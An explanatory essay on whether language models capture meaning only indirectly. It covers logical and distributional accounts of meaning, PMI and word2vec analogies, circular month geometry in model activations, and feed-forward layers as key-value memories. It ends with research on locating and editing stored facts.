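# Whether neural networks trained on text model meaning only indirectly, through the structure of their weights

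## What does it mean to say that a network models meaning only indirectly?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how a piece of text is likely to continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Engineers make one by adjusting a neural network, a large system of simple numerical units, until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. Nobody specifies what the words mean. The finished system can still translate, summarise and answer questions, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether anything inside it counts as meaning.

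Earlier work on language and computers modeled meaning more directly. In a logical grammar, the designer writes rules that give each sentence its truth conditions, the circumstances under which it is true. "Every cat sleeps" becomes ∀x (cat(x) → sleeps(x)), which is true just when everything in the set of cats is also in the set of sleepers. In a knowledge base, the designer enters defined terms and the relations between them, for example, that a scalpel is a kind of surgical instrument and a surgical instrument is a kind of tool.

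Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *Making AI Meaningful Again*, offer a small specimen of the direct method. They start from the words "Boats can float on water. To float, they enclose air, which gives them buoyancy" and arrive at this formula, with the quantifiers left out:

boat(x) ∧ water(y) ∧ R₁(x, y) ∧ air(z) ∧ (R₂(x, z) ∧ buoyancy(w) ∧ R₃(x, z, w)) → R₁(x, y)

R₁ stands for "floats on", R₂ for "encloses" and R₃ for "gives". The formula is flawed because "floats on" appears in both the conditions and the conclusion, which makes the formula true of anything. But a reader can find the flaw in a minute because the designer wrote the meaning down, and being open to this kind of checking is much of what makes the formula a direct model of meaning. A language model contains no such formula. People who say that it models meaning only indirectly have this contrast in mind, though they go on to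 make rather different claims.

### Inside a language model

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a neural network as layers of units joined by connections, where each connection carries a number called a weight. A unit multiplies every number that reaches it by the weight on the connection, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

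output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The w's are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every input. The x's and the output are activations, the numbers the network computes for a particular input.

Text enters the network as tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. For each token, the network stores a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, which starts out the same in every sentence. Layer by layer, a mechanism called attention revises this vector by mixing in information from other tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention allows the vector for "it" to take up information from "class". Researchers also call the revised vector an embedding, so the word covers both what the weights store and what the network computes in context. This design, called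 the transformer, dominates the field.

Training consists of guessing the next token. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that might follow:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. The standard penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. If the model gave "be" a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1, and if it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. An algorithm adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. The loss is calculated only from tokens and probabilities, with no term for whether the text is true, the things it describes or what the writer had in mind.

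Engineers turn the result into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations, then on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty.

### Sense, reference, intentionality and structure

"Meaning" covers several things that a network might have or lack. The logician Gottlob Frege separated two of them. The reference of an expression is the thing it picks out, and its sense is the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus, but they differ in sense, which is why astronomers had to discover that they were the same.

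A mental state or an expression has intentionality when it is directed at something. This has no special connection with doing things on purpose. The object need not exist, so a child can wait up for Father Christmas even though he isn't real. Intentionality is central to phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the point of view of the person having it.

A structure is a pattern of relations, considered apart from the things related. For example, three people of different ages can share a structure with three rods of different lengths. If we pair the oldest person with the longest rod, the next oldest with the next longest, and so on, then one person is older than another exactly when the first person's rod is longer. In general, a set A with a relation R and a set B with a relation S share a structure if there is a one-to-one pairing f of A with B such that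 R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) does. Distances among a network's vectors could match similarities among cats, lions and dogs in this way. They could also match only how the words "cat", "lion" and "dog" are used in English prose, which would be a smaller achievement.

### Three claims in one word

"Indirectly" sometimes means that training never targets meaning. This is plainly true of next-token training, where the loss measures only how well the network predicts the next token. It is a little less clearly true of a chatbot, because people who rank responses for honesty have to understand them, and some of that understanding affects the weights through the rankings, though nobody in the process states what a word means.

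Little follows from this training claim by itself. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing except predict tokens and so cannot have more sophisticated abilities. The training objective shaped the weights, but we can't infer from it alone what they came to encode.

A much stronger claim is that the network learns only relations among expressions. The blog essay *Language Models and Meaning* defends this claim by arguing that every theory of meaning ties language to something outside language, such as objects and properties (Frege and Bertrand Russell), social practice, or thoughts. A model trained only on text, the essay argues, has learned "patterns between words and words alone", so it lacks any such tie. For example, "A scalpel is a surgical instrument" is true because of what the words mean, and "A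 scalpel is sharp" is true because of how scalpels are, but on this account both are only likely strings to the model.

That argument draws its conclusion too quickly from the training data. People wrote the text, mostly about things, and the patterns among their words may partly reflect the patterns among those things. Linguists have long held that words with similar contexts have similar meanings, an idea called the distributional hypothesis. Whether such patterns could amount to grounding, the connection between a word and the thing it is about, is a hard question, and the fact that training used only text does not settle it. The essay also gives no evidence that a model's activations are alike for the two sentences in the scalpel example, and finding out would require examining those activations.

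The remaining claim, the access claim, is that investigators must recover whatever the network has learned, because nobody wrote it down. They have several tools for this. A probe is a small model that researchers train to detect some property, such as whether a noun is plural, from a network's activations. An intervention is a change to activations or weights that tests whether behaviour changes as the researchers predicted. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds the activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tracks some property of the input.

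None of these claims implies the others. An electronic thesaurus relates words only to other words, so the content claim is true of it. The other claims are not, because its compilers set out to record meaning and anyone can read its entries directly.

Unlike a network trained on text, a network trained to name what is in a photograph is trained directly to match nouns to things, and it learns about pictures as well as nouns. Only the access claim holds for it. Landgrebe and Smith cite research in which such networks relied on surface regularities of the images, such as the green grass behind a cow or the grey asphalt behind a car. No engineer had built in this reliance, and researchers had to investigate the networks to find it.

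The training claim could hold on its own for a weather service that predicts the next word of its bulletins using a table of how often each word accompanies each thermometer reading. The service's target is the next word, not meaning, but the table still connects words with temperatures, and anyone can see from it that "frost" goes with readings below zero.

The training claim and the access claim are both true of a language model that has only been trained to predict the next token. The content claim is disputed, and people often argue for it with evidence that supports only the other two.

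The answer matters because anyone who tries to identify what a model takes its words to mean assumes that the model has a structure that represents meaning and uses it to produce its output. If either assumption is false, the resulting interpretation reflects only the investigator's method.

### The case for writing meanings down

Jobst Landgrebe, of the Cologne firm Cognotekt, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, regard the absence of stated meanings as a defect that training alone cannot fix. They define meaning as the relevance, for their actions and thoughts, that people attach to what they perceive. People come equipped to do this. The two cite experiments in which infants track solid, bounded objects well before they acquire any grammar, and infer that learning a language requires already having certain distinctions, such as those between object and process or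 between individual and category.

A network starts with no such stock. It is "agnostic", in their term, and can only mimic the input-output pairs that engineers feed it. An ontology, by which they mean a formal catalogue of the kinds of things in some domain and the relations between them, directly represents what people talk about. A network instead builds what they call simulacra, and they doubt that it can build even those for simple facts of the form "entity A relates to entity B".

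Their alternative is a pipeline:

text ⇝ Γ ↷ Δ ⊢ φᵢ ∈ Ω

Software first translates the text into Γ, a set of formulas in a logic rich enough for natural language but too rich to compute with. It then rewrites Γ as Δ, in weaker logics that a theorem prover can handle. Finally, the prover checks which formulas φᵢ in Ω follow from Δ. Human experts wrote Ω beforehand for one type of document, and it contains the meanings the designers want the system to find. If the system cannot complete an essential step, it passes the document to a person.

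A German claims-checking company used this system on about 70,000 car-glass repair bills a year. The system checked each bill in a quarter of a second, compared with seven to ten minutes for an expert, and its error rate was below 0.3 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent for the best human. These are the developers' own figures, though they are easy to believe for so narrow a task. Landgrebe and Smith add that a network trained end to end would need billions of appraised bills, while the whole German market produces two or three million a year.

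This is a decent case for stating meanings explicitly where the documents are uniform and mistakes cost money, but it doesn't extend much further. The pipeline starts with neural networks that correct errors and tag parts of speech, so the direct model depends on an indirect one. Experts must write a new Ω for every domain, and Landgrebe and Smith concede that the result bears little resemblance to general intelligence. Their argument that systems without stated meanings must fail at language in general relied on how networks were performing in 2019.

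### What became of the predictions

The best transformer in the paper that introduced the design scored 28.4 for English to German and 41.8 for English to French on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a machine's translation matches a human reference. Landgrebe and Smith put an average bilingual speaker's score at 75 to 85. They blamed the gap on the network's vector space, which they thought represented word forms and grammar but had no dimensions for meaning.

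If that were the reason, machine translation should have stayed shallow. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reviews the yearly WMT campaigns, in which annotators mark errors in translations by competing systems and in a human translation entered by the organisers. The human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024, when it finished between second and ninth. The result places machines well beyond a device that handles only grammar, though not above the best human translators, since annotators found errors in between 19 and 42 per cent of the human translations' segments in 2024. It also weakens BLEU as evidence, because a poor match with one human translation means less when that translation is not the best available.

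The organisers have responded with harder material. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports a move to more complex sources and to whole documents of several paragraphs. Cohere's report *North Small Translate* (2026) describes an older, widely used test set as mostly "solved" by the top systems and the 2026 set as significantly harder.

A second prediction failed sooner. Landgrebe and Smith compared "The cat caught the mouse because it was slow" with the same sentence ending in "quick". They held that networks could not make the inferences needed to work out what "it" refers to, which require some knowledge of predators and prey. Such pairs are called Winograd schemas. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) report in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that no system did much better than chance in 2016. In May 2019, two months after Landgrebe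 and Smith revised their paper, a system reached 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1 per cent.

Kocijan and colleagues, some of whom had built the test, concluded that it was a poor measure of common sense, not that machines had acquired common sense. The successful systems had also received extra training on problems of the same type, so they were trained directly to identify what a pronoun refers to.

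Landgrebe and Smith also expected networks to remain tied to the narrow correlations in whatever annotated data engineers had the resources to prepare. Training on plain text removed the need for that annotation. As Millière and Buckner note, a model that has only learned to predict text may also be able to translate or solve mathematical problems. Networks did need a lot of data, however, and the amount has grown from millions of sentence pairs to trillions of words.

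A transformer keeps a vector for every token and uses attention to relate them. Landgrebe and Smith's argument went wrong partly because they believed that a transformer compresses each sentence into a single vector of 1,024 numbers and so loses the relations between its words.

The inference that, because nobody stated the meanings, the system will fail wherever meaning is needed has not held up. This does not refute the definition of meaning behind it, since no translation score can show that anything is relevant to a machine in the way food or danger is relevant to a person. Some of the practical complaints also still apply. Millière and Buckner report that superficial changes in the wording of a task can make performance collapse, and engineers still cannot read the reason for an output directly from the weights. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) still maintain in *Why Machines Will Never Rule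 the World* that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, and they now apply the argument explicitly to large language models.

In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) seek a logical account of meaning that leaves the neural network in place. They define a "semantic encoding", an explicit mapping between the network and a body of logic, so that logical formulas describe what the network computes. They acknowledge that such an encoding is hard to identify in practice, and they compare the difficulty with long-standing problems in the philosophy of mind.

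## How does learning to predict text create relations between words?

Asked to fill in the blank in "The ___ sat on the throne", most English speakers would guess "king" or "queen", and few would guess "spoon". A program that makes such guesses well has to give "king" and "queen" similar probabilities here and in thousands of other sentences, and it can do this by storing similar numbers for the two words. Decades before engineers trained networks on text, linguists had described how similar words tend to appear in similar contexts.

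### The company words keep

In *Distributional Structure* (1954), the American linguist Zellig Harris defined the distribution of an element of language as the sum of all its environments. An environment consists of the other elements that occur with it in an utterance, each in a particular position. Harris thought linguists could describe any language completely in these terms, without appealing to meaning. Three years later, the British linguist J. R. Firth put the idea into a slogan, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

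Computer scientists took from this work the distributional hypothesis, that words in similar contexts have similar meanings. They usually credit it to Harris, but he concluded only that the structure of form in a language and the structure of meaning are similar in various respects, not identical. Sound changes, borrowings and forgotten metaphors can leave one word with several unrelated meanings, and a person's stock of meanings can grow for years while their language hardly changes. Harris found a closer match between form and meaning in connected discourse, above all in mathematical proofs.

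In *The Distributional Hypothesis*, Sahlgren (2008) takes the stronger view that distributional representations are complete accounts of linguistic meaning if we grant the assumptions of distributional research. Anyone who counts reference as part of meaning will reject those assumptions, and the hypothesis has trouble with opposites even if we leave reference aside. "Hot" and "cold" both appear beside "water", "weather" and "tap", so their distributions are much more similar than their meanings.

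### From counts to vectors

To use the hypothesis, a program needs a measure of how strongly a word and a context go together. Raw counts are a poor measure, because "the" is common next to almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c))] = log [#(w, c) × |D| / (#(w) × #(c))]

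Here #(w, c) is the number of times word w occurs with context c, #(w) and #(c) are the total counts of w and c, and |D| is the number of word-context pairs in the corpus. PMI is zero when a pair occurs as often as it would by chance, positive when it occurs more often, and negative when it occurs less often.

Take these invented counts, in which the contexts are nearby words:

| | throne | work | he | she |
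|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| queen | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| man | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| woman | 2 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

Each row and column adds up to 20, and the whole table to 80, so the expected count in each cell by chance is 20 × 20 / 80 = 5. "King" occurs with "throne" 8 times, which gives a PMI of log(8/5) = log 1.6, or about 0.47. It occurs with "work" only twice, which gives log(2/5) = log 0.4, or about −0.92.

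A program could use each row of PMI values as a word's vector, but with a real vocabulary each row would contain tens or hundreds of thousands of numbers. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec, a program that learns much shorter vectors by making predictions.

Its best-known method, skip-gram with negative sampling, starts by giving every word and every context a vector of random numbers. The program takes a genuine pair from the corpus, such as "king" with "throne", and makes k fake pairs by joining "king" to contexts drawn at random. It then estimates the probability that a pair is genuine from the dot product w · c, which it gets by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

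P(genuine | w, c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·c))

After each estimate, the program adjusts the vectors slightly to raise the probability for the real pair and lower it for the fake ones, without ever calculating a PMI.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed in 2014 that the procedure heads towards PMI all the same. Over the whole corpus, the program meets a given pair #(w, c) times as a genuine pair and about k × #(w) × #(c) / |D| times as a fake. Its best estimate is the genuine share of the total. For "king" and "throne" with k = 1, it meets 8 genuine pairs and 5 fakes, so the best probability is 8/13 and the best odds are 8 to 5. Under the formula above, the odds equal e^(w·c), so the dot product has to be log(8/5), which is the PMI. For any k, the optimum is:

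w · c = PMI(w, c) − log k

If we stack the word vectors into one matrix and the context vectors into another, the product of the two is a table of PMI values, each reduced by log k, so the program factorises a shifted PMI matrix. Two words that have the same PMI with every context will therefore have the same vector, as long as the context vectors point in enough different directions for any two different word vectors to give different products.

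The proof assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every dot product to reach its best value independently of the others. Vectors used in practice have too few dimensions for this, and training favours accuracy on frequent pairs over accuracy on rare ones. When Levy and Goldberg trained the method on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia with k = 1, it missed the best possible score by 31.4 per cent with 100 dimensions and by 7.4 per cent with 1,000. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) derives the same factorisation without the assumption about dimensions.

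### King − man + woman

Word2vec became famous for arithmetic with words, and the invented table shows how the arithmetic works. We subtract the PMI row for "man" from the row for "king" and add the row for "woman":

- throne: log 1.6 − log 0.4 + log 0.4 = log 1.6
- work: log 0.4 − log 1.6 + log 1.6 = log 0.4
- he: log 1.6 − log 1.6 + log 0.4 = log 0.4
- she: log 0.4 − log 0.4 + log 1.6 = log 1.6

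The result is exactly the row for "queen", because the counts for "king" and "man" have the same ratios as those for "queen" and "woman", and logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences. "King" occurs four times as often as "man" with "throne", a quarter as often with "work", and equally often with "he" and with "she". The learned vectors obey the same equation if they have reached the optimum, because one copy of log k remains on each side and the two cancel.

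The raw counts in this table would pass the test too, but only because each context depends on either rank or gender and never on both. Suppose we add the context "gown" and count it once with "man", 4 times with "king", 3 times with "woman" and 12 times with "queen". The raw counts now give 4 − 1 + 3 = 6, which is half of what we need, while log 4 − log 1 + log 3 = log 12. (The extra column also makes the row totals unequal, which puts the PMI sum off by the same small amount in every context.)

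*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this condition. In its model of text, words have yes-or-no attributes such as royal or female. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words occur together by 1 + s if they agree on it and by 1 − s if they differ, where s is the strength of the attribute. The logarithm turns this product into a sum with one term for each attribute, so we can subtract "male" and add "female" without changing "royal". The invented table follows this pattern with s = 0.6. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) summarises work by other researchers that derives the linear relations from the geometry of the PMI matrix, with weaker assumptions about how people produce text.

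Real text follows the pattern only roughly. Levy and Goldberg tested word2vec on questions such as "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to what?", with about 190,000 words to choose from. Its best score was 61.9 per cent on a mixed set and 62.7 per cent on a set about grammatical forms, such as "good" and "best". Those scores are far above chance, but they overstate how well the arithmetic works, because the three words in the question were excluded as answers. If the word closest to king − man + woman is "king", it is excluded, and "queen" can be chosen if it is the next closest. Levy and Goldberg also combined similarities by multiplying and dividing them, which worked better than literal addition.

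The algorithm also matters. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to compress a PMI table, scored at most 44.8 per cent on the grammatical questions, although it matched people's ratings of word similarity slightly better than word2vec did. A PMI table with its negative values set to zero, and no neural training, scored 65.5 per cent on the mixed set, the best result there. So the relations come mainly from the counts, and the compression method determines which of them are preserved.

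### A vector for each use

Word2vec stores one vector per spelling. "May" is both a month and an auxiliary verb, and its vector blends the two. A transformer can keep them apart, because attention revises each stored vector in context. In simplified form, the vector x at position i changes like this:

new xᵢ = xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V xⱼ

The numbers aᵢⱼ are shares that add up to 1. The network calculates them by comparing the vector at position i with the vectors at that position and each earlier one. The matrix V, which the network learns during training, determines what information passes from position j to position i. After attention, each layer passes the vector through ordinary units, and the next layer repeats the process on the results.

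To predict the next token, the network takes the dot product of the last position's final vector, h, with an output vector u for each token t in the vocabulary. It then converts these dot products into probabilities. When the predictions are as good as possible:

h · u(t) = log P(t | all the preceding text) + a constant

The constant is the same for every t. This closely resembles the word2vec result, except that the context is now everything written so far. Two passages that people continue in the same ways need nearly the same dot products, so training tends to bring their vectors together, even if the passages look very different.

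A transformer can therefore learn relations that no table of word pairs contains. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain the same words, but different sentences follow them, and a network that tells them apart has a lower loss. Pair counts still matter. Karkada and colleagues cite several studies in which transformers learned simple correlations between tokens before more complicated ones.

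### Why the months form a circle

Earlier researchers, among them Joshua Engels and colleagues, had found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Karkada and colleagues trace the circles to a symmetry in how people write. In English text, how often two months occur near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. "April" goes with "June" about as strongly as "September" goes with "November", given how common each word is. In symbols:

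P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance between i and j)

The PMI of two months then depends only on the distance between them. In a twelve-by-twelve table of these values, each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last value moved to the front.

From here the derivation takes a few steps. Word vectors with limited dimensions can't reproduce the whole table, so they keep its strongest patterns. A pattern here is a list of numbers, one for each month, that the table merely rescales when we multiply the two together (an eigenvector). For a table that wraps round in this way, the patterns are waves:

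cos(2πnm/12) and sin(2πnm/12)

where m is the number of the month and n is the number of complete waves in a year. If we shift a wave along, we get a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so adding up shifted copies can never produce a new frequency. Co-occurrence falls off smoothly as months get further apart, which makes the slowest wave the strongest. Along the two strongest directions, month m therefore has the coordinates (a cos(2πm/12), a sin(2πm/12)) for some number a, and these are the points of a circle. Faster and weaker waves add ripples, which bend the circle into the shape of a saddle. For weekdays, we replace 12 with 7.

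Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so the same reasoning places them along an open, rippled curve. If two American states co-occur less often the farther apart they are, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map, and a linear probe can recover a state's approximate position. Karkada and colleagues prove that the probe's squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/r for positions along a line and 1/√r for positions on a map, where r is the number of patterns the probe uses.

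They tested the theory on 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words, and on the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. For the states, they also used EmbeddingGemma, another Google model, which turns whole texts into vectors. The predicted circle, curve and map patterns appeared in the Wikipedia vectors and, at least roughly, in the larger models. The theory predicts the shape of these patterns better than their size. Its proofs assume that the PMI table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the actual eigenvalues are negative, so the theory usually gets the absolute strength of the waves wrong.

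"May" distorted the circle of months in the Wikipedia vectors, so Karkada and colleagues had to leave it out when they calculated the main directions. In Gemma, when the prompt was only "May", the word stayed out of place in every layer. When the prompt was "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its place in the circle layer by layer. The theory doesn't explain this correction because it covers only fixed word vectors.

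Karkada and colleagues reset every month-to-month entry in the Wikipedia table to the value expected by chance. Vectors of 1,000 dimensions still put the months in a circle in the right order. The information came from other words, such as "ski", which occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach", which does the reverse. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The month-to-month entries are only 144 of the table's 625 million, so resetting them hardly changes a pattern that runs through the whole vocabulary. Karkada and colleagues compare this with a 2020 finding by Chiang and colleagues that word analogies still work after the removal of every sentence that contains both words of a pair from the analogy.

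### Parallel patterns in distant vocabularies

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for relations between groups of words that have little to do with each other, such as kinds of water and temperatures. Boiling water goes with 100 °C and icy water with about 1 °C, so they examined whether a model arranges its vectors for kinds of water in the same pattern as its vectors for temperatures.

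To get a vector for each concept, they took the difference between Gemma's average activations on passages that mention it and on passages that do not. They then calculated "moves", the differences between pairs of these vectors, and measured how similar each move was to the others in its group. If the move from icy to boiling water resembles cold-to-hot more than cool-to-warm, then the move from 1 to 100 °C should resemble 8-to-55 more than 15-to-35. Across 18 expressions for water, the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.62. When the expressions were paired with temperatures at random, the correlation averaged 0.31 and was below 0.41 in 95 per cent of pairings. The random average is above zero because moves that share an endpoint resemble each other anyway.

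The direction from one kind of water to another was almost unrelated to the direction between the matching temperatures. The average cosine between them was 0.07, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The two groups shared a pattern of relations but not a direction for "warmer".

The familiar metaphors of argument as war, ideas as food and importance as size gave similar results. The passages for "attack" described only armed assaults, so the alignment did not come from metaphorical uses in the test material. The findings largely held in two larger models, OLMo-3.1-32B and Qwen3-32B, though less consistently for ideas and food. Doctor, patient and clinic should also line up with lawyer, client and law firm, but only 2 of 10 pairs of professions passed the test. Cowley and colleagues suspect that the professions lie too close together for their method to work. That may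 be right, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and the professions match role by role more neatly than any of their other examples.

The temperature vectors are also open to some doubt. Adding a good vector for 40 °C to the activations should make the model write about 40 °C, but at the layer used for the main result, only 40 per cent of the Celsius vectors met a modest standard on this test.

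Cowley and colleagues propose that models keep related groups in parallel because the groups can then be compared with little computation. They acknowledge that they have not shown a model using the parallel. For water and temperature, there may be a simpler explanation, like the one for months. If words for water and figures for temperature each tend to occur near their neighbours on the scale, the two groups will form curves of similar shape whether or not the network compares them. This explanation is harder to apply to "attack" and "criticise", which don't lie on any obvious scale.

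### Explained, or explained away?

The work on months only partly undermines the idea that the circle in Gemma represents a concept of the calendar. Karkada and colleagues also found the circle in vectors they calculated directly from a table of Wikipedia word counts, without training a neural network. So the circle alone can't show that a language model has any grasp of the calendar that a table of counts lacks.

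The geometry also follows the text where the text differs from its subject matter. The curve formed by the vectors for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. Gemma reads years digit by digit, and its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar. The strongest pattern in its vectors for American states separates names of two tokens, such as New York, from names of one.

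A structure can represent something even when we can explain where it came from. Seasonal changes in how fast wood grows fully explain tree rings, and they are also why we can tell a tree's age from its rings. An explanation shows that a structure doesn't represent the facts when the structure would have been the same whatever the facts were. The circle of months depends partly on the seasons. "Ski" occurs with "December" because people in much of the English-speaking world ski in winter and write about it. If the seasons didn't affect what people did, phrases such as "from March to May" might still arrange the months in a circle, but the circle would lose the indirect links that preserved it when Karkada and colleagues removed the direct ones.

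The statistical account therefore explains both the structure and why it carries information about the year. Karkada and colleagues go further when they discuss colour words, which other researchers have found arranged like a colour wheel. They call this arrangement "a form of perceptual grounding", but their derivation does not support that. It derives distances between vectors from counts of words, and how colours look affects those counts only through the habits of the people who wrote the text.

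## What do the weights hold, and what exists only while the network runs?

Gemma's corrected vector for "May" came into existence only when the network ran on a sentence that showed "May" was a month. Before that, the weights held just what the network needed to compute it.

A network's weights are dispositions. A sugar lump is soluble even when dry because of its molecular structure, but it dissolves only when someone puts it in water. Likewise, the weights determine what the network would compute for any text, and the activations are what it computes when it runs on a particular text. The weights remain after the run ends, but the activations do not.

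Most of the evidence about meaning in networks concerns activations, because probes and sparse autoencoders work on them. The claim that a model captures meaning in the structure of its weights is about the weights' disposition to produce activations. An orderly pattern of activations shows that the weights can produce it, but not whether all of them are involved or only one part, or whether the same part would be involved for a different sentence.

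For a simple layer that multiplies its input x by a matrix W, we can write down exactly how training leaves its mark. After each example, the algorithm changes W by a small multiple of the product of two vectors, the input xₜ and an error signal gₜ. The trained layer's response to a new input is therefore:

Wx = W₀x − η Σₜ gₜ (xₜ · x)

W₀ is the matrix before training and η is the step size. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) expresses any linear layer trained this way as a function of its training examples. Each old correction affects the new output in proportion to the dot product of the old input and the new one. This is loosely comparable to what phenomenologists call sedimentation, the settling of past experience into habit, but the network keeps only the total of the corrections. Nobody can read the examples off W, just as nobody can tell from the number 12 whether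 it came from 7 + 5 or 9 + 3.

### Keys and values

The ordinary units that follow attention in each layer make up what engineers call a feed-forward layer. These layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each unit works like an entry in a reference book, with a key that determines when to consult it and a value that it then supplies:

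output = Σᵢ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The key kᵢ consists of the weights on the connections into unit i, and the value vᵢ consists of the weights on the connections out of it. The function f turns negative numbers into zero. If x · k₁ is 2 and x · k₂ is −1, the layer adds 2v₁ to its output and nothing from v₂.

Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer model with 247 million weights, trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random, found the 25 training passages that produced the largest response to each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in those passages. The students found at least one pattern for every key, and in each layer their patterns covered between 65 and 80 per cent of the passages. In layers 1 to 9, the passages mostly shared surface features, such as ending in the word "substitutes". In the higher layers, they more often shared a topic,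 such as television programmes.

These results are a little less impressive than they look, because the students saw only the passages that each key responded to most strongly, and the top passages for an arbitrary direction in the vector space might well share something too. One key in layer 5 tracks spelling better than meaning. It responded to passages ending in "press", some about video games in which players press buttons and others about press conferences.

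The values were harder to interpret. Geva and colleagues turned each one into a ranking of possible next words. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the key's best passage up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess. In the lower layers, the two words almost never matched.

The network usually blends hundreds of entries, rather than looking up one at a time as the reference-book picture suggests. A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 units in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction was not the top prediction of any single value. The key-value account has nevertheless lasted. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these stored vectors with the features that sparse autoencoders find and concludes that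 the vectors are almost as easy to interpret.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

If the weights store facts as values, researchers should be able to change a fact by replacing its value. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested this by trying to make a model complete sentences about the location of Seattle's Space Needle with "Paris".

To find the right layer, they first used causal tracing on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights. They recorded every activation in a normal run. They then added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Finally, they repeated the noisy run with one clean activation vector restored. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points.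 Restoring the contribution of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

Meng and colleagues inferred from a network's activations that the weights in its middle feed-forward layers supply facts about a subject as the network processes the end of the subject's name. They tested this inference with a method they called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

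ROME changes W, the matrix that contains all the values of one feed-forward layer. Its key is not the incoming weights of a single unit, as in Geva and colleagues' account, but the whole pattern of activity k across the layer's units, which W turns into an output vector Wk. To obtain the key for the Space Needle, k\*, the researchers ran the network on the name after various short random texts and averaged the patterns at its last token. They then searched for an output vector, v\*, that would make the network predict "Paris". The search penalised any change in how the network continued "Space Needle is a", so that the landmark would move without turning into something else. The last step replaces W with:

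Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C records how strongly the layer's units are active together on a sample of Wikipedia text. If we multiply the new matrix by k\*, the fraction comes to 1 and the output is Wk\* + v\* − Wk\*, which is v\*, as intended. For any other pattern k, the output shifts by the vector v\* − Wk\* multiplied by this number:

s = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The shift is zero when s is zero, and the formula minimizes the total disturbance to other patterns. On 10,000 test questions, editing raised the share of desired answers from 22.2 to 99.8 per cent. Each edit works in only one direction, from the subject to the fact about it.

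### Editing a fact where it isn't

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether edits work best at the layers where causal tracing locates a fact. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, completed correctly. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

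Part of the reason may be that ROME hardly ever failed, which left tracing little variation to predict. ROME scored 99 per cent on average at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these broader tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

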